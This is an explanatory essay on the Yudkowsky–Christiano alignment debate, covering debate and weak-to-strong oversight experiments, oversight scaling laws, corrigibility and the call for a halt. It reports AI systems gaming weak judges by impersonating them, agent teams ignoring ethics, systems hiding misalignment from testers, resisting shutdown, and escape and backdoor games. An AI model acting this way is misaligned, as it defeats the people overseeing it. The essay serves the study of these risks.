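Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust one powerful predictor to imitate people faithfully couldn't use the same method to align an AGI directly. He concluded that the scheme would not produce an aligned AGI "unless you already have an aligned superintelligence". He still thought the idea of trustworthy imitation might prove vital, and he continued to recommend funding Christiano generously. He noted that no MIRI paper could align an AGI either, and he thought it odd to expect anyone to have a workable scheme already.

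Christiano thought that MIRI's alternatives would face most of the same difficulties. In his view, researchers who study idealized agents would also have to learn which kinds of optimization cause trouble and how to get a desired property without an unwanted one. He described work on topics such as decision theory as "procrastinating on the key difficulties". Such work might avoid those difficulties if people gave up large-scale machine learning, but he thought that would be a very serious handicap.

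Much of Yudkowsky's case also assumes that overseers will be far weaker than the system they oversee. Christiano rejected this assumption in 2017. He agreed that a large enough black box would kill the people dealing with it. But before anyone tries to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, he said, people can build one with an IQ of 199 and use it to help train the next. Alignment would be an inductive invariant, a property present at the start that every step preserves. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky would object that a learner powerful enough for even the first step might already contain something dangerous, and that a less careful developer could build the IQ-200 system directly. Christiano replied that the first step needs only an AI similar to existing ones, so anyone who expects it to fail should say what those systems can't do.

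Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but more of them are needed. If each of fifty steps independently has a 99 percent chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all fifty do is about 61 percent. That might satisfy Yudkowsky, who would accept slightly better than even odds. At 98 percent per step, the chance falls to about 36 percent.

### What experiments have found

Christiano wanted to settle the question about short-lived agents by experiment. In the comments on the 2018 exchange, a supporter of the scheme predicted that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations that people could break tasks like inventing Hessian-free optimization into tiny pieces without each person acting like a transistor in a computer. Two years later, another commenter asked whether these demonstrations had appeared and thought they had not. The supporter reported reasonable progress on somewhat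 easier questions, including physics problems, but said it was much slower than hoped. This is mild evidence for Yudkowsky's doubts about capability, though slow progress in organizing people does not show that the work can't be divided.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether aligned parts make an aligned whole. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, they gave twelve tasks both to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten tasks required a business proposal and two required software, and each offered some reward for behaving badly. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals. Single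 agents refused more often, but about 78 percent of the gap remained when the researchers left out refusals.

The transcripts look much like Yudkowsky's bureaucracy. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, ignored ethical problems that a single agent would have considered. When some agents raised concerns by email, others stopped writing to them. But with the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on the business proposals and nearly vanished on a medical task, though it did not shrink on a news recommendation task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap for the OpenAI models they tested. The results support Yudkowsky's claim that alignment does not automatically carry over from the parts to the whole, which Christiano had already granted. They also suggest that better agents can sometimes fix the problem. None of the teams was superhuman, and most of their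 failures were neglected constraints that a person could recognize.

Other experiments test whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. In early experiments, short debates did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. Debate did improve accuracy in some later experiments where the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, but that may have been partly because the debaters helped find evidence. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judge could see everything. One model answered a programming or logic problem, another criticized the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings,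 the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge checked less when it had a critic.

Debate also helps human judges, though not hugely. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Each person chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI advocate did not help. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers had led about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, so the debates corrected some errors but left many. Results for AI judges were mixed: GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet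 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

Training is a harder test than a single debate, because a model can gradually learn what its judge fails to notice. Yudkowsky predicted in 2018 that a system trained to win the approval of much less intelligent people would learn to manipulate them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues observed a mild version of this at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the only judge. Its rewards rose, but its accuracy eventually fell. Thirty percent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90 percent of its answers.

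They then added a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. But in preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic learned to overwhelm the judge with long criticisms and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think this is probably what happens by default. They got good results with limits of up to 150 words, but such limits also prevent a critic from fully explaining a subtle mistake. The results support Christiano's hope for oversight that holds up under optimization, at least for a modest gap in ability. They don't address the harder half of X-and-only-X, because the experiment measured whether the final answer was right, which corresponds to testing for X in the Rubik's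 Cube example.

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by labeling its training examples. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to teach one with four billion to predict which chat replies people prefer. They scored methods from 0, no better than the weak teacher, to 1, as good as training on correct labels. Two researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning known methods, and a team of Claude agents found a method that reached 0.97. Another of the agents' methods gained only half a point when tested on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, which was within the noise. So imperfect supervision can bring out much of a stronger model's ability, but not yet reliably. The stronger models also had no reason to hide anything, so the results are weak evidence about dishonest systems.

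*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives some support to Christiano's small steps, reporting larger improvements in alignment when teacher and student are close in size. But a smaller teacher is usually also a worse one, so the size of the gap may not fully explain the result.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how a whole chain of steps would do. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or resist a "Houdini", and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

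p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then imagined a chain in which each Guard oversees a slightly stronger system, which becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the probability for the chain is the product of the probabilities for the steps. They chose the best number of steps for each game and estimated the chance of overseeing a system whose general ability was 400 points above that of the first Guard:

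| Game | Estimated chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Debate, with the judge as Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates fall further for stronger systems. Extra steps helped most in games where Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so dividing a large gap into smaller ones doesn't always help. The percentages are poor forecasts for real AI development, because the games are simple, the researchers told the models to be deceptive, and the calculation treats the steps as independent. The results still show that an argument by induction needs a high success rate at every step, and the rates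 in these games were not high enough.

None of these experiments tests whether people could use a limited number of human samples to remove a patient, dishonest predictor. In most of them, the researchers could also measure success against correct answers, which overseers of a superhuman system would often lack.

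## Why fixes tested on weaker systems may not hold for stronger ones

When an oversight experiment goes wrong, the researchers can change the setup and try again. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky traces nearly all the danger to the first critical try, when a failure can no longer be corrected this way. He grants that people can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand. He expects that if people had unlimited retries, they would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

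Christiano replied two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky often conflates that claim with a much stronger one, that experiments and failures beforehand can't teach people anything about alignment. He notes that researchers already have small-scale examples of alignment failures to study, and standards for interpretability that they can't yet meet. Christiano worries more that developers can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it in time. Yudkowsky does say that weaker systems provide information, so the two disagree about how much of that information will still apply to stronger ones.

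### From safe training to dangerous use

Suppose developers train an unaligned system by having people label its outputs as good or bad. They can do this only while the system is too weak to hurt them, because a superintelligent system's first bad output might kill the people doing the labeling. But the developers eventually want the system to do something very powerful, so whatever alignment it learned in safe conditions has to survive a large distributional shift, meaning a difference between the situations in training and those after it. A million failed attempts at a huge real-world task would also be too expensive, even if each failure were harmless, so developers have to train on something cheaper, which creates a similar gap.

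In a November 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, which MIRI published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, Rohin Shah imagined a system that learns to answer emails and tweets while users rate its replies. He saw no particular reason to expect this training to keep the system safe if it later designed nanotechnology, but no strong reason to expect it to fail either. He thought that what people want might be "natural" enough for the system to learn from safe tasks alone. Yudkowsky agreed that some things generalize very far, since humans evolved on the savannah and now work in the vacuum of space. He expected the system's skill at achieving outcomes to generalize that far, but not its willingness to accept correction.

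Christiano doubts that there will be a large jump in ability. He sees nothing in the foreseeable ways of building AI that requires one, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. That is a good answer to the picture of a single leap from emails to nanotechnology, but it is less convincing for one situation Yudkowsky describes, in which a system really could defeat its creators and knows it. Even with gradual training, developers can't safely rehearse that situation. They can stage an imitation with a weaker system and train it to behave well there, but Yudkowsky expects this to produce only local fixes, which would break in a much smarter system with very different thoughts.

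### Problems that appear late or come back

Yudkowsky expects some alignment problems to stay hidden until systems become very capable, and others to return after a patch has suppressed them. In *AGI Ruin* he makes a rough guess at how many will appear late. He expects that systems will at some point deceive their developers by deliberately looking more aligned than they are. Nobody knows whether this problem will appear early or late compared with others, but if it falls in the middle, about half of the others will first appear after systems have begun to deceive the people testing them. Researchers could try to bring those problems out early, but he thinks this helps only if they foresee all the dangerous ones, produce them in weaker systems, and find solutions that still work later.

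Christiano finds this argument misleading because researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the rest. So he doesn't think the hidden problems change the overall chance of success much. His reply works if a solution to deception found in weak systems also holds in strong ones, which Yudkowsky doubts.

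Even a clear warning might not help. When Shah asked for a concrete story, Yudkowsky imagined DeepMind scaling up something like MuZero, its game-playing program, until the system started trying to manipulate people. He was willing to assume that the company would take this seriously, but in his story the easy ways to stop the behavior would remove the visible sign and leave its cause in place, while other developers got closer to AGI. Shah agreed that people would be in trouble if alignment were as hard as Yudkowsky believes and there were no agreement not to race, but he didn't think alignment was that hard.

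*AGI Ruin* includes a related warning about interpretability. If developers train a system against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are misaligned, and a detector flags 90 of those and none of the others. Discarding the flagged models reduces the share of misaligned ones from 10 percent to about 1 percent. But the detector missed the ten that remain, so running it again provides no further reassurance. For that, developers would need a different detector that they had not used for selection.

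*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of a surface fix that failed. Elon Musk's company xAI instructed its model Grok not to shy away from well-supported politically incorrect claims. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk said he had tried and failed to fix the model by changing its written instructions, and complained that the trouble lay in the underlying model. The case shows that changing instructions can be a shallow fix, but it doesn't show that better training would also fail, and the problem here was obvious to everyone.

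### Evolution and the generalization of ability

Yudkowsky's best-known example of ability growing faster than alignment is human evolution. Natural selection strictly favored inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, including through relatives. It produced people who can fly to the Moon but don't try to maximize copies of their genes, and who invented contraception. For a long time, the difference between what people wanted and what spread their genes hardly mattered. Yudkowsky estimates in *AGI Ruin* that farming came about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise in human ability, and even farming didn't immediately break the link between the two. Then technology advanced quickly, and many of the old assumptions failed together. He expects a sharp gain in AI ability to similarly break several safety properties at once.

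Yudkowsky also offers a theoretical reason. If a system has a false belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects it. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the loss function in every training situation but differs from it elsewhere. In a second conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky explained why he expects goal-directed reasoning to spread so widely. He said that the brain is large but the pattern that makes its behavior coherent is simple, and a simple pattern can apply to situations that are only weakly similar. Ngo thought such powerful abstractions usually apply less neatly to the real world. He cited Yudkowsky's earlier emphasis on AI systems that improve themselves, noting that plain scaling made systems very capable first. Yudkowsky replied that he had been right about self-improvement but had missed something else that happened sooner. Ngo pointed out that the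 argument about goals also assumes nothing else will make it much less relevant, and that this assumption could be wrong.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued to Shah that almost every training task rewards the kind of thinking that succeeds across many fields, while the particular values people care about are not built into the tasks. Shah answered that Internet text contains a lot of human values, and that training on human feedback is not very far from them. Shah is surely right that a model can learn from this what people value, but it is less clear whether the model will act on those values. Even Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a system learns an accurate picture of the world more robustly than it learns a general habit of being nice.

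Christiano considers evolution a weak analogy, mostly because developers, unlike natural selection, can shape training deliberately. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he suggests animal breeding instead. He thinks people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might break down only far beyond current human ability. One commenter who agreed with almost everything else in the post was unsure about this.

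Breeding seems closer to what AI developers do, but breeders select for behavior they can observe. Christiano himself writes that, above some level of ability, systems with a very wide range of motives would perform well in training, because good performance helps them preserve their influence. It is therefore hard to separate those motives by selecting for good behavior. The analogy is a reason to be less confident in Yudkowsky's prediction, and Christiano claims little more for it than that.

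### Corrigibility and goal-directed reasoning

One response is to build a system that lets people correct its mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks this property, called corrigibility, conflicts with goal-directed reasoning. A robot with the goal of fetching coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down, because "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", and almost any other goal gives a system the same reason. He compares training a system to be corrigible with teaching a good calculator that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on the problems used in training, but he expects general skill at arithmetic to override it on new ones. He thinks the alternative, a system whose goals exactly match people's and that needs no correction, is even harder to achieve on a first attempt.

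Soares explained to Shah why good behavior in a weak system tells people little about how it will behave once it is stronger. A young AI system might accept corrections because it is corrigible, because it is pursuing good outcomes on its own account, or because it is pursuing something else entirely and calculates that resistance would risk a shutdown. All three can produce the same behavior while the system is weak, but they lead to different behavior once it is strong enough to resist.

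Shah offered cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) as evidence that goal-directed systems can at least be cautious. A CIRL system is uncertain about exactly what people want and treats their behavior as evidence about it, so it has a reason to ask questions and avoid actions it can't undo. Yudkowsky replied that the system does this only to gather information. Once it has learned enough, it stops responding to people and won't let anyone shut it down. That would be fine if it had learned the right goal, but nobody knows how to choose starting assumptions that would lead it there. Shah agreed about the shutdown but kept to the narrower claim that a system can reason toward goals and still try to find out what people want, which CIRL does support.

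Yudkowsky also relies on MIRI's failure to find a coherent design that would accept shutdown without seeking it. Christiano thinks this is not much evidence, because society has spent very little effort on the problem and he doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most problems that established fields routinely solve. Thornley's theorem about shutdown buttons is better evidence of a real difficulty, because it doesn't depend on how talented MIRI's researchers were. But designers can also use such a theorem to see which conditions they might give up.

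### Asking AI systems to do the alignment research

When Ngo and Yudkowsky first debated in September 2021, Ngo suggested using AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. He thought a system might understand the world much better than people do and still be much less inclined to pursue goals in it, especially if its training consisted of answering questions. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to present any of his replies as his "main argument", because he had fitted them to Ngo's questions.

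Yudkowsky told Ngo that alignment research was one of the more dangerous jobs to give an AI system, because the system would have to think in great detail about how to write AI programs and about human psychology. He would rather have a superintelligence design nanotechnology. He also doubted that developers could train the useful abilities without the harmful ones. In his example, a system that learns to drive red cars will be very close to being able to drive blue ones, even if it has never driven a blue car. Developers might get it to refuse, but they can't keep it from having nearly all the skill it would need.

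Ngo answered that some abilities might still be missing. A system that practices only on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it is doing after a week, just as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, became incoherent over long texts. Yudkowsky thought limits like this were worth using but would not make a powerful system safe. He recalled a language model that had trained on roughly 380 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time and then worked with about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase, and neither of them could say how far beyond its training length a model could go.

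Shah made a different case for limited systems. Partial measures don't solve alignment, but they can raise the level of ability at which a misaligned system becomes fatal. To be fatal, a system that only proposes plans has to be clever enough to write a deadly plan that the people carrying it out don't recognize as one. If enough such measures raise the fatal level above the level at which AI systems can do enough to end the danger, people have a safe range to work in. Shah thought the chance of this was far from trivial.

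Yudkowsky thinks a system that can do world-saving work can't be weak enough to be safe, because the work itself makes it dangerous. He compares asking for such a system to asking for water that isn't wet. When he pressed Shah for examples, Shah suggested AI assistants that label the parts of a neural network in plain language, rewrite the network as a readable program, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky had thought of similar ideas and wanted people to try them. But he expected better transparency to produce stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people, without a way to build one that wasn't. Shah pointed out that developers could also train on the bad cases the assistant found, and correctly predicted that Yudkowsky would regard this as another trick with loss functions.

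Christiano doesn't think there is a single level P that systems have to reach. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he expects AI to help in small ways, by suggesting ideas and finding flaws in them, well before it can double the pace of AI research. By the time it can, it should greatly speed up alignment research too. He adds that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field.

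In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares dispute this for alignment. They argue that people still can't tell good alignment plans from bad ones, despite having had years to judge one another's plans with nobody trying to fool them. Asking a system for new plans until nobody can find a flaw doesn't remove the flaws. They add that if operators notice a system is misleading them, they still don't know how to make it stop. Christiano's rule holds very well for mathematics, where a simple program can check a long proof. It is harder to apply to a claim about how a system will behave once it is smarter than anyone, because people can't run the decisive test. Alignment research includes both kinds of work, and AI systems could do a good deal of the checkable kind before anyone had to trust them with the rest.

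### The predictions of 2021 and the record since

Critics complain that almost no evidence could count against Yudkowsky's position. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) faults the book for offering little empirical support. In 2022, Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's predictions tend to apply only at some later stage, which makes his record almost impossible to assess, and offered to make competing forecasts. The 2021 conversations do contain a few statements about AI that people can now compare with events.

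Ngo told Yudkowsky he thought an AI system could become far better than people at proving theorems without having any goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky said his view of intelligence didn't rule this out, since a fairly shallow system might manage it by memorizing a huge number of proof patterns and searching through them. He thought such a system would become dangerous later than most, but he saw no way to save the world with proofs alone.

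AI systems have since become much better at mathematics. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. But developers also train and use today's leading models as agents, so these results don't show whether a system could have this mathematical ability without agency. Developers didn't try to separate the two, because agents are useful.

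Yudkowsky also suspected in 2021 that adding more layers to models like GPT-3 would not be enough to produce a "GPT-6" that was a true AGI. OpenAI now has models with that name, but it did much more than add layers, including a great deal of reinforcement learning, so his guess remains untested in the form he gave it.

Some researchers have become much more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The article disputes their optimism. Well-behaved models are some evidence for Shah's view that alignment may generalize, but for the reason Soares gave, they are weak evidence about systems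 that could overpower people.

### The call for a halt

MIRI's response is now to try to keep AI abilities limited. It wrote in December 2025 that it had focused on technical research until about 2022 and had since turned to raising the alarm. It holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI's governance team, describes how countries might do this by limiting the scale of AI training and restricting certain research, while people kept access to today's safe uses of AI.

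Such a treaty is meant to bring about the worldwide stop that Yudkowsky called necessary in 2022. Christiano agreed that preventing powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, and that governments have often failed to coordinate in this way even when the stakes were clear. But he gave success much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival overall, and he preferred ordinary political influence to a plan in which one AI lab gains overwhelming power and imposes the policy itself. MIRI has since moved a long way toward that preference.

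Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at several rival AI companies had issued a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down yet.
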